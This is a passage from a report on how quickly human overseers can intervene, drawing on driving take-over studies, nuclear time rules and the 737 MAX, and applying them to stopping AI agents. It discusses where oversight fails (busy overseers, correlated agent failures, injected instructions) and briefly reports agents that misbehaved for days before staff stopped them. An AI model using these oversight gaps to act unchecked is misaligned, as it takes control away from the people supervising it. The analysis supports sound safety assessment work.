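| First control action | 2.7 s on average | 520 averages from 129 studies |
| Awareness of the situation | More than 7 s | Awareness was still poor with a 7-second budget |
| Stable control | 7 to 9 s | Average take-over time plus 4 to 6 s |

The last two rows are much less certain than the first, because they show how much time drivers had rather than when each driver recovered. The recommended budgets may also be too short, because in eight of the ten studies the researchers recommended the longest or only budget they had tested.

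Faster take-overs are not necessarily safer. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter take-over times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes. Haste may have caused some of this, but drivers also respond fastest in the most dangerous situations. Soares and colleagues found both short take-over times and few crashes in simple experiments where drivers had no other task, probably because those take-overs were easy. Only eight of their 36 studies reported crash rates, so there is far more evidence about speed than about safety.

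Very long budgets may also cause problems, because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that results improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. The hypothesis is plausible, but researchers have not yet measured the curve.

### How the experiments differ from real roads

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. People in a simulator are not in danger, so they may respond less urgently than they would on the road. But as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, participants also know they are in an experiment and may expect something to happen.

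Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers reported from real test cars. That is less than half the average in Zhang's review. Ordinary drivers may be slower, because the people in these cars were testing the automation and had a particular reason to watch it.

Practice also shortens the take-over times measured in experiments. According to Soares and colleagues, most studies gave drivers a few minutes of training, which usually included practice at taking over. In many studies, each person then took over several times, and drivers are about a second faster on their second attempt. On a real road, a driver might go months before the first request to take over. An assessor should therefore use results from each person's first take-over. If a study reports only an average over repeated trials, it would be reasonable to add up to a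 second to that average.

The experiments also provide little evidence about long, uneventful drives. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse how long the automation had been driving or how drowsy people were, because many studies did not report this. Because attention declines quickly during a watch, take-over times from short sessions probably underestimate how long a driver would need after doing nothing for two hours.

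Silent failures are also rare in this research, with only 34 of the 520 averages coming from conditions without a take-over request. The 2.7-second figure therefore mostly describes drivers who received a request, and an assessor should not use it for a car that stops steering in a bend without warning.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their average take-over times cannot predict crashes, which may involve an exceptionally slow driver, such as one who has fallen asleep. The averages also cannot show which time budget is safe. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the take-over time for every event.

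### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads without constant supervision. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h but now allows up to 130 km/h. When the driver must take over, the car issues a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car may begin to stop, but normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began.

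The automation keeps driving during those ten seconds. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds and immediately switch off any entertainment on the car's own screens. This doesn't affect handheld phones, and using one delays drivers more than watching a screen hands-free.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average take-over time, and slightly longer than the seven to nine seconds that drivers seem to need for stable control. One earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite also considered ten seconds adequate, and another concluded that less than seven was too short for a fully distracted driver. The rule looks reasonable for a typical driver. Averages cannot show whether it is long enough for the slowest drivers, but a late response need not cause a crash, because the car stops itself if nobody takes over.

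Under the regulation, the driver may get less than ten seconds of warning before a danger. If a load falls from a truck ahead, the car has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the load. At 130 km/h the car travels about 360 m in ten seconds, so it may reach the load sooner than that. If a collision is imminent, the automation has to brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure of the car or its automation, the car may start to stop immediately, and the regulation allows that the system may no longer meet all its requirements. The ten seconds therefore apply when the automation still works well enough to keep driving, which is not the case in many sudden failures.

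The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has not detected both within the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A driver could therefore fall asleep up to 45 seconds before the demand begins.

This version of the regulation took effect in January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a later amendment mainly restricted lane changes, and the amendment's summary mentions no change to the ten seconds. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under those rules from Regulation 157.

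The best-known Level 3 cars are disappearing from the market. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz has shelved its system, which worked at up to 95 km/h, and now offers a Level 2 system. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW dropped its Level 3 option because of low demand and limited benefit to customers. These are commercial reasons, so they do not show that drivers failed to take over safely. Development also continues, and *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Volkswagen received permission for Level 3 road trials in the Chinese city of Hefei.

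The move back to Level 2 makes the existing research less relevant to the cars people can buy. Only 62 of the 520 average take-over times in Zhang's review came from Level 2 automation. Drivers of Level 2 cars have to notice problems themselves, and Regulation 157 does not guarantee them ten seconds to take over.

### What carries over to other systems

The general patterns probably apply to other kinds of overseer. People respond faster when a situation is urgent, when they have practised and when an alert does not rely on sight alone. They respond more slowly when their hands are busy with something else. When the average response is slower, response times are also likely to vary more, although an assessor should check this for the system in question.

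The times themselves are harder to apply to people who oversee AI agents. A driver has one familiar task, sits within reach of the controls and is well practised at steering and braking. A look at the road often shows which action is needed. An employee who oversees an AI agent may be doing other work when an alert arrives. They may have to find the right window, read a log and choose between pausing the agent, removing its access and letting it finish. Few people have practised this, and the screen may not show which choice is right.

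The closest equivalent to a driver's take-over would be an employee who has a stop button within reach and instructions to press it as soon as an alarm sounds. Two or three seconds might be a reasonable first guess for how long pressing it takes, which the assessor should test. But pressing the button corresponds only to the driver's first touch of the brake. The employee still has to check that the agent has stopped and find out what it has already changed, and driving experiments don't measure how long that takes.

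## Comparing the time needed with the time available

Take-over times leave out part of the time needed, such as the delay before a car alerts its driver. To judge whether a person can act in time, an assessor has to estimate how long each stage takes, combine the estimates and compare the total with the time available. The time needed and the time available both vary, so the result is a probability that the person will be too late.

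### How to make the comparison

The assessor should take one failure and one action at a time, because the point of no return can differ between actions.

1. Describe the failure, the harm and the action that would prevent it.
2. Find the point of no return. Engineers can often calculate it, for example from a car's path, or measure it in tests.
3. Work back to the first sign that a person could notice, which gives the time available.
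4. Estimate how long each stage takes: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and waiting for the action to take effect. Each estimate needs a typical value and a slow one, and should include any allowance for startle and surprise.
5. Combine the stages. A computer can draw a random time for each stage, add them up and repeat this many thousands of times.
6. Count how often the total exceeds the time available. This is the chance that the overseer is too late.
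7. Add the chance that the overseer never notices the failure or chooses the wrong action.
8. Compare the result with the success rate that the safety claim requires.

An assessor who has timed the whole response in realistic trials can use those times directly and skip steps 4 and 5.

Response times usually cluster around a typical value, with a few that are much longer. A lognormal distribution has this shape and only two parameters, the median m (half of responses are faster) and the log standard deviation σ, which measures the spread. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, recommends this distribution for the time operators need because it fitted measured completion times better than the alternatives.

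If there are few measurements, the assessor can ask experienced staff how long half of the crews would take, and by when 95% would have finished. The spread is then

σ = ln(95% time / median) / 1.645

In one of the NRC's examples, half of the crews would get a portable generator working within 30 minutes and 95% within 40 minutes, which gives a lognormal distribution with a σ of about 0.17. A lognormal fits poorly when overseers fall into two groups, such as those at their desks and those at lunch. The NRC suggests estimating several points of the distribution separately in such cases.

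### A worked example

The figures in this example are made up for illustration. An AI agent opens a live database by mistake and will start deleting records ten seconds after its first wrong command appears on the screen. An overseer is watching and can cut off the agent's access. The total time needed to do so, including the time the cut-off takes to work, is lognormal with a median of 7 seconds and a σ of 0.5.

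If A is the time available, the chance of being too late is

1 − Φ(ln(A / m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. Here ln(10/7) is 0.36, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.71. About 24% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the overseer is too late on about 24% of occasions.

The same formula, turned round, gives the time available that a safety claim would need:

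| Share of occasions on which the overseer must be in time | Time available needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 s |
| 90% | 13 s |
| 95% | 16 s |
| 99% | 22 s |
| 99.9% | 33 s |

To raise the success rate from 50% to 99%, the overseer needs more than three times as long. The result also depends heavily on the spread, σ. If σ were 0.28, a value the NRC suggests, the overseer would be too late in only 10% of cases. But researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived that value from actions inside nuclear control rooms, and the NRC warns that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere. The take-over times of the drivers with a 60-second countdown imply a σ of about 0.45, so 0.5 is plausible for an overseer with little practice.

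### Why averages mislead

The average time needed in this example is 7.9 seconds. An assessor who compared this average with the ten seconds available would find a margin of about two seconds and might approve the design, even though it fails about one time in four.

In an average response time, fast responses offset slow ones. An overseer who stops the agent five seconds early on Monday and one second late on Tuesday is two seconds early on average, but Tuesday's stop still came too late. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution*, warn that a single estimate can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. The NRC's software does not accept a single number for the time operators need.

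The NRC does accept a single value for the time available, although this time also varies. Deleting a database, for example, may take seconds or an hour, depending on its size. In an NRC example, operators need a median of 20 minutes to act and have a median of 30 minutes available. If both times vary, the operators are too late on about 0.29% of occasions. If the time available is always exactly 30 minutes, this falls to 0.013%.

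The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. When the NRC replaced the lognormal distribution for the time available with a Weibull distribution that had the same median and 95% values, the chance of being too late rose to 2.5%, because very short times were more likely under the Weibull. An assessor should therefore try several shapes and distrust a claim that depends on a single one.

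### Adding failures that the overseer misses

So far the calculation assumes that the overseer always notices the failure eventually. If they sometimes never notice it, the assessor has to add this as a separate probability:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − chance of missing it) × (1 − chance of being too late)

Suppose the overseer never notices 5% of failures.

| Time available | Too late | Too late or never noticed |
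|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 24% | 28% |
| 16 s | 5% | 10% |
| 22 s | 1% | 6% |
| 60 s | Almost 0% | 5% |

Extra time helps at first, but the overseer can never succeed more than 95% of the time, so a claim of 99% would be false even if the agent waited all day. If the estimate of noticing time already includes missed failures as very long delays, the assessor must not count them again.

The NRC uses the same formula to add the chance of mistakes in understanding, deciding and acting. It estimates the chance of lateness by assuming that people work at their normal pace, and it treats time pressure as raising the chance of error. In practice people may hurry, which makes them less likely to be late but more likely to make a mistake. Ahumada, Beard and Null, writing for NASA, propose measuring how accuracy falls as people speed up and using the results to estimate error rates. An assessor who shortens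 the time available should therefore also raise the estimated error rate.

### Stages that share a cause

When the computer draws a separate random time for each stage, it treats the stages as independent, but delays in different stages often occur together. A tired overseer may notice the failure late, take longer to understand it and then fumble with the controls.

Two stages might each take four seconds on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds. If they are independent, a slow first stage often comes with a normal second one, and the total exceeds 16 seconds about 1.4% of the time. If the same tiredness slows both stages equally, the total exceeds 16 seconds about 4.4% of the time. The average total is eight seconds in both cases, so an assessor who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

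The error can be larger when a claim depends on a second person to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each person misses 10% of failures, and half of those misses occur because an alarm they both rely on stays silent. Both then miss at least 5% of failures, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying their miss rates.

The NRC accepts that no opportunity to correct an error is truly independent of the error. It allows analysts to count a later correction only if the mistake is reversible, there is a sign that something is wrong, somebody is responsible for watching for it, and enough time remains. It also notes that a crew that is slow with one action has less time for the next.

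When one cause, such as tiredness, slows several stages of the response, the assessor can run the calculation separately for alert and tired overseers and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Timing the whole response in trials also accounts for shared causes, provided the trials include tired overseers.

### The 30-minute rule

Nuclear engineers often avoid detailed estimates by not relying on operators in the first minutes of an accident. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, sets out the best-known version of this approach. Safety systems should start automatically in any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and the plant should stay safe for about 30 minutes without help from its operators.

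The guide divides the response as follows:

1. The plant needs a safety system.
2. An alarm or display shows the operators this need, and the 30 minutes begin.
3. The operators finish diagnosing the fault and are ready to act.
4. The 30 minutes end. The designer may now count on the operators to start acting, or later if they would need longer to get ready.
5. The operators complete the action.
6. The last moment passes at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe.
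7. The plant reaches a safe state.

Suppose operators are ready after 12 minutes and need five minutes to act. They would finish after 17 minutes, but the designer has to assume 35 minutes. If the safety system must start within 32 minutes, the design does not meet the rule, even though most crews would have plenty of time.

The 30-minute rule is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are stressed and face many alarms they do not yet understand. It gives designers a reason to build safety systems large enough to work without human help. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is therefore not evidence that people need 30 minutes, or that they will succeed if they have them.

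Other bodies use similar figures. According to ONR, the association of Western European nuclear regulators also uses 30 minutes, but starts counting from the event instead of the alarm. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives two examples of suitable minimum times: 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system early or restore one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. The rule applies only to the accidents that a plant's design must withstand. Analysts use realistic times when they estimate the overall probability of an accident.

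ONR allows less than 30 minutes for some simple jobs. A crane driver, for example, is already at the controls, recognises the few possible faults easily, and always responds by stopping the crane. An employee whose only job is to stop an AI agent when a clear alarm sounds might qualify for the same reasons, but someone who has to read a log and choose between several actions would not.

### The American time standard

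In the United States, the main standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8. An early edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set out how to decide whether a designer may leave an action to operators or must automate it. *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1984), a report by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, explains how a draft of the standard worked.

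The designer started with the time from the event until the plant would exceed a safety limit, then subtracted the time the equipment needed to work and the delay before the first alarm. For example, the operators had 16 minutes if the plant would reach its limit after 20 minutes, the pumps needed three minutes and the alarm sounded after one. The designer then tested whether this left enough margin before anyone acted and enough time to carry out the action. If the time was too short, the designer had to automate the action.

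The draft gave operators more time in rare and severe accidents, assuming these would be more stressful and less familiar. Simulator tests only partly supported this approach. *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions* reports that operators of boiling-water reactors generally responded within the draft's times, but their response times did not depend systematically on the event's severity. Limited data also suggested that they omitted more than 5% of the required actions.

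Kozinsky and colleagues concluded from simulator tests and real events that time alone is a poor basis for assigning tasks to operators. Operators are certain to fail if they have too little time, but they can still fail when they have enough. The researchers built a computer model that produces a distribution of completion times and allows for errors. Its predictions broadly agreed with records of one type of real event, a failed relief valve, but the researchers considered this too little evidence to show that the model works in general.

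The NRC considered making a time rule compulsory. For its cost estimate, the NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The NRC called the uncertainties very large. It closed the matter in 2000 without a new requirement, because plants had since improved their training and emergency procedures.

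The nuclear industry maintains its own standard. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants should validate and track the times they rely on.

### The THERP diagnosis curve

The 30-minute rule treats minute 29 and minute 31 very differently, although an operator is hardly more reliable two minutes later. A diagnosis curve avoids this problem because the chance of failure falls gradually as the available time increases.

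The best-known curve gives the probability that a control-room team has still not diagnosed an abnormal event a given time after a clear signal. It belongs to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and colleagues developed at Sandia National Laboratories. The *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* is the manual for THERP.

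| Time since the signal | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |
| 60 minutes | 0.01% |

For the first 30 minutes, these values are close to a lognormal distribution with a median of four to five minutes and a σ of about 0.6. After that, the curve falls more slowly than the lognormal. This makes sense if some teams settle on a wrong explanation, because more time does little to correct them.

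The curve relies mainly on expert judgement, so it is less precise than its round numbers make it look. It covers only diagnosis, so the analyst has to add the time needed to carry out the action. Later researchers used simulator exercises to build separate curves for different groups of actions, which is an improvement because some events are much harder to recognise than others.

Simulator tests cannot easily confirm the lowest failure probabilities. An international study, whose conclusions the NRC published in 2014, compared the predictions of several methods with how 14 crews performed in a simulator at Halden, Norway. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. A test of that size can show that a method is far too optimistic about a difficult task, but it cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

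The curve describes trained teams with written procedures, and its shortest time is one minute, whereas a driver in a bend has about one second. An assessor therefore should not read the curve as a general law about people. The method of comparing two distributions also works for shorter events, but the times have to come from people doing the task being assessed. The NRC has applied the method to an emergency in a confined space with 60 seconds available.

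### Common errors in the estimate

Many estimates use data from people who expected the event. In the worked example, suppose the overseers in a trial know that the agent is about to fail, and their median time is 5 seconds instead of 7. If the spread is the same, the assessor would predict that 8% of interventions come too late, but the true figure is 24%.

Companies may also test their most capable operator, who often helped design the system. If that person has a median time of 4 seconds and a σ of 0.3, they would be too late about once in 1,000 attempts. This result is accurate only for that operator, not for whoever is on duty on a Sunday night. The NRC advises analysts to collect average times as well as estimates for the fastest and slowest crews.

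An estimate of the time needed can also easily leave out the time an action takes to work. The NRC counts all the time until the plant reaches the required condition, because cooling a reactor takes much longer than starting to cool it. Suppose the median of 7 seconds in the example covers only the time until the overseer presses the button, and the agent takes another 3 seconds to stop. The overseer then has to press the button within 7 seconds, and is too late in half of cases.

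### One overseer for several systems

An estimate for one system assumes that the overseer is free when that system fails. This may be false if the same person watches several systems, or if several safety cases rely on the same engineer. Each safety case can still look sound when an assessor reads it alone.

Suppose an employee oversees 20 AI agents. Each agent needs help about once every two hours, and each request takes three minutes. The employee therefore spends half their time on requests and will already be busy when about half of new failures occur. If a failure leaves ten seconds to act, they will almost certainly miss it if they are busy, and will still be too late 24% of the time if they are free. Overall, about 62% of interventions fail.

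The employee also has less time to watch each agent. If they look at each one for 30 seconds in turn, they return to it every ten minutes. This matches the earlier example of ten-minute checks, so they would take 15 minutes on average to notice a silent failure that each check has a 50% chance of catching, even without interruptions.

Both calculations assume that the agents fail at different times. Agents that run on the same model may fail together, for example after a faulty update or when they all read the same malicious instruction. If the employee takes 7 seconds to stop the first of ten agents and only 2 seconds to stop each of the others, because the employee now knows what is wrong, the last one stops after 25 seconds. A button that stops all of them at once would avoid this delay, but a false alarm would then interrupt the work of all ten agents, so the employee may hesitate to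 press it.

The NRC notes that a response can take longer when several events need the same staff or equipment, or when a single hazard, such as a storm, affects several reactors on one site. An assessor should therefore list every system that relies on each overseer, and repeat the calculation for the largest number of those systems that could plausibly fail together.

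## Testing the response times that designers assume

Designers often assume how quickly people will respond to a failure instead of measuring it. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

### How one faulty sensor moved the nose

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to raise the nose when the wings already meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

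MCAS originally relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wings. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what happened if that sensor read too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted:

1. MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 10 seconds.
2. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel.
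3. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.
4. This continued until the pilots turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. They then had to trim by hand.

The false reading also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook, which normally means the aircraft is close to a stall, and the crew saw alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

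### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing made on the basis of FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted control movement, and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by trimming.
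- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

These assumptions led Boeing to rate unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four hazard levels. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that rating was too low to require a second sensor as a backup, so the pilots were the backup. But Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, with the FAA's approval, and most 737 MAX pilots did not learn that it existed until after the first crash.

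Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots received none of the other warnings it would have triggered. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots respond to the movement, whatever its cause. Such a test can show whether pilots can counter the movement, but not whether they would recognise it among several other warnings.

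### What the three crews did

Three crews faced the failure on passenger flights, two of them on the same aircraft.

| Flight | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Trimmed the nose back up after a 10-second movement | After several more activations, the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the trim back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he cut it out again. The crew landed safely. |
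| Lion Air 610 | Trimmed the nose back up after a 10-second movement | MCAS activated again about 5 seconds later. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Began to trim about 3 seconds after a 9-second movement ended, and corrected only part of it | The captain countered the second movement, and the crew then used the cutout switches. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again. MCAS activated 5 seconds after the crew's last short trim inputs. |

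The Ethiopian captain therefore began to trim about 12 seconds after the stabiliser started to move. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS repeatedly and had several minutes in which to use the cutout switches, so a slow first response does not explain that crash. They lacked understanding more than time, like the crew of Air France Flight 447, to whom the NTSB compares them.

Trimming the nose up was a sensible reaction, but it held MCAS off for only five seconds. To end the failure, the pilots had to recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency in which the trim moves by itself, and use the cutout switches. An assessor who timed only the first response would not have measured how long this took.

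Boeing had also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one. When Indonesian investigators later tested this in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot had not countered.

### Where the four seconds came from

The House committee reports that Boeing expected pilots to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, traces this figure to FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots know which failure is coming, so the guidance requires them to wait before responding. The delay allows at least one second for recognising the failure and one to three seconds for reacting. Manufacturers then assumed that ordinary pilots would respond within the total time.

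An international panel of regulators that reviewed the aircraft's certification found no studies to support these times. Manufacturers could assume a recognition time of one second without any evidence and had to justify only a shorter one.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would take longer. In November 2012, one of its engineers reported a simulator test in which the trim ran away during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and rated the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough.

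Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 mention both results, describing a four-second response as typical and one of more than ten seconds as catastrophic. Boeing could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The 737 MAX's former chief engineer told the committee that he had always known runaway trim would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene, but the pilot in the test did intervene and was still too late.

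Democratic staff wrote the committee's report without Republican staff, according to KTVQ, a Montana television station. But there is little dispute about the central point, because Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

Even if pilots typically respond in four seconds, the slowest could take much longer. If response times followed a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 seconds and a σ of 0.5, the spread used in the earlier example of an AI agent, about 3% of pilots would take more than ten seconds. This is only an illustration, and the ten-second limit applies to the turn that Boeing tested, not to the two accident flights.

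### What measured response times suggest

The FAA paid for a review of research on how pilots perform, by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*. It describes simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots responded to alerts that called for immediate action:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 2 to 3 s |
| Deciding what to do | 5 to 6 s |
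| Starting to act | 1 to 2 s |
| Total | 8 to 11 s |

This is at least twice the four seconds Boeing assumed, even though alerts warned the pilots that something was wrong. Response times are very different in other situations. In an early test of a collision-warning system, pilots took between one and seven seconds to move the controls. With a later version, which warned them of the other aircraft 40 seconds in advance, pilots averaged less than two seconds, but they had also received several warnings during the test.

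Pilots took much longer when the automation did something they did not understand. In one simulator study, the automation levelled the aircraft off during a descent to stop it from going too fast. Only 7 of the 16 pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed, and they took 18 seconds on average. All the pilots responded correctly when added cues showed that their settings conflicted with the automation.

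Test pilots are a poor guide to how airline pilots will respond. *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023) reports a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. An international panel pointed out that the airline pilots in Casner's 2013 experiment took substantially longer to respond than FAA guidance suggests, even when they expected the failure.

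Cardosi and colleagues warn against applying response times from one group of pilots to all pilots, and they regard simulator results as a best case. Their review therefore gives no better number than four seconds, and a manufacturer still has to measure how quickly pilots respond to the particular failure.

### The part played by training and maintenance

The crashes had other causes besides Boeing's assumptions. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight faced the same fault and landed safely, so a correct response was possible. Their captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer, but the aircraft took off on its next flight with the same sensor error. The House committee identifies at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor. It also cites press coverage of Indonesia's accident report, which blamed the airline's maintenance and pilot errors as well as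 the design.

The NTSB accepts that training and experience affect how pilots respond. After the first crash, the FAA had an instruction added to the flight manual for crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned the electric trim back on. However, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the new instructions listed many possible symptoms that did not clearly identify the failure, and did not explain MCAS.

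Better training and maintenance might have prevented both crashes, but that does not justify the original safety claim. If a design relies on pilots to step in, the claim has to hold for the pilots and maintenance that airlines actually have. A manufacturer that counts on special training should also make sure pilots receive it, and it is difficult to train pilots on a system that their manual does not mention.

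### What has changed since the crashes

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with all the possible warnings taken into account, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same of manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners.
3. Inform foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it.
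4. Develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write these methods into the FAA's regulations and guidance.
6. Develop design standards for tools that show pilots which failure matters most.
7. Require such tools in airliners.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, bars the FAA from approving a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has shown that it used realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of scientific consensus. The law also requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with different levels of experience in their operational evaluations.

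The rule on response times does not take effect until the FAA issues regulations after an expert review. The law sets no deadline for these regulations and lets the FAA decide which ones are necessary. The rule applies only to new approvals, so it does not require manufacturers to recheck the assumptions behind aircraft already in service.

New guidance has come slowly. In 2022, the European regulator published a memo on human factors in hazard assessments. A year later, GAMA was still recommending that the industry develop a method for demonstrating realistic response times, and in early 2024 the FAA was still compiling data on pilots. The FAA (2024) describes a project on design standards for alerting systems, planned for mid-2024 to late 2025. GAMA offered regulators an industry report on predicting crews' errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024).

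In August 2026, the FAA asked for comments on new human-factors guidance, but according to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026), the guidance is about controls such as touchscreens, switches and knobs. An assessor should not take an aircraft's certificate as proof that anyone has measured how quickly its pilots respond.

### How to run a better test

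The same mistakes are possible with any system that relies on an overseer. A test that avoids them would work as follows:

1. **Fix the pass mark.** Before the test, the assessor writes down the time available, the required success rate, the number of participants and what counts as success.
2. **Recruit representative users.** They should have the training, experience and workload of the people who will do the job. The system's designers and test pilots should not take part.
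3. **Create the fault at its source.** In the case of MCAS, this means feeding the simulator a false sensor reading, so that every warning appears. To test the overseer of an AI agent, the assessor could give the agent a corrupted instruction in a copy of the real system, instead of showing the overseer a made-up alarm.
4. **Do not announce the failure.** Participants should believe they are doing ordinary work, and the failure should come at an unpredictable time.
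5. **Let the failure continue.** If it would recur in real use, it should recur in the test. The clock stops when the participant's action has ended the danger, not when they first touch a control.
6. **Count everyone.** A participant who never finds the right action has failed, and the assessor reports that result along with the slowest times.

Choosing representative users can be difficult. Cardosi and colleagues point out that pilots from foreign airlines make results harder to interpret, because the FAA does not control their training. For example, pilots working in a second language can take longer to respond to a malfunction because they have to translate technical words in the checklist. But if these pilots will fly the aircraft, their slower responses should be included in the results. The test will then need more participants to measure the wider variation in response times.

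Once participants have seen an unannounced failure, they will expect it next time, so each person can provide only one result. The assessor should also ask them not to tell later participants what happened.

### How many people to test

If all n participants respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. The table also shows how often a test of each size would reveal a problem that affects one person in 20.

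| Participants, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 14% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |

When the FAA evaluates pilot training for a new aircraft, it usually tests two or three crews in addition to its own pilots. Even if three crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be more than half.

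Even a small test can cast doubt on an assumed failure rate. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated the risk of further accidents by assuming that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. At that rate, a test of two pilots would include a failure only about 2% of the time, yet in Boeing's 2012 test, one of the two pilots responded too late. The test was too small to establish the true rate and used an earlier version of MCAS, but its result was a good reason to test more pilots.

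Even assuming one failure in 100, the FAA's analysis predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. If crashes rise in proportion to the failure rate, a rate of one in ten would have meant more than 150.

The assessor also has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. To show a failure rate of at most 5%, the assessor could allow no failures among 59 people, or one among 93. An assessor who plans for 59, sees one failure and keeps testing more people until the result looks acceptable will approve too many unsafe designs.

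Recording exact times gives more information than counting successes and failures. If 20 people all respond within the limit but several barely make it, the design probably has too little margin. The assessor can fit a distribution to the times to estimate how many people would be too slow, but with 20 results, the estimate depends heavily on which type of distribution the assessor chooses.

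## How quickly people have stopped AI agents

An AI agent works through software for hours or days, which may give its overseer far more time to act than a driver or a pilot has. In two July 2026 incidents with detailed public timelines, staff stopped the agents within hours of the alert that made them act, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for days or weeks.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

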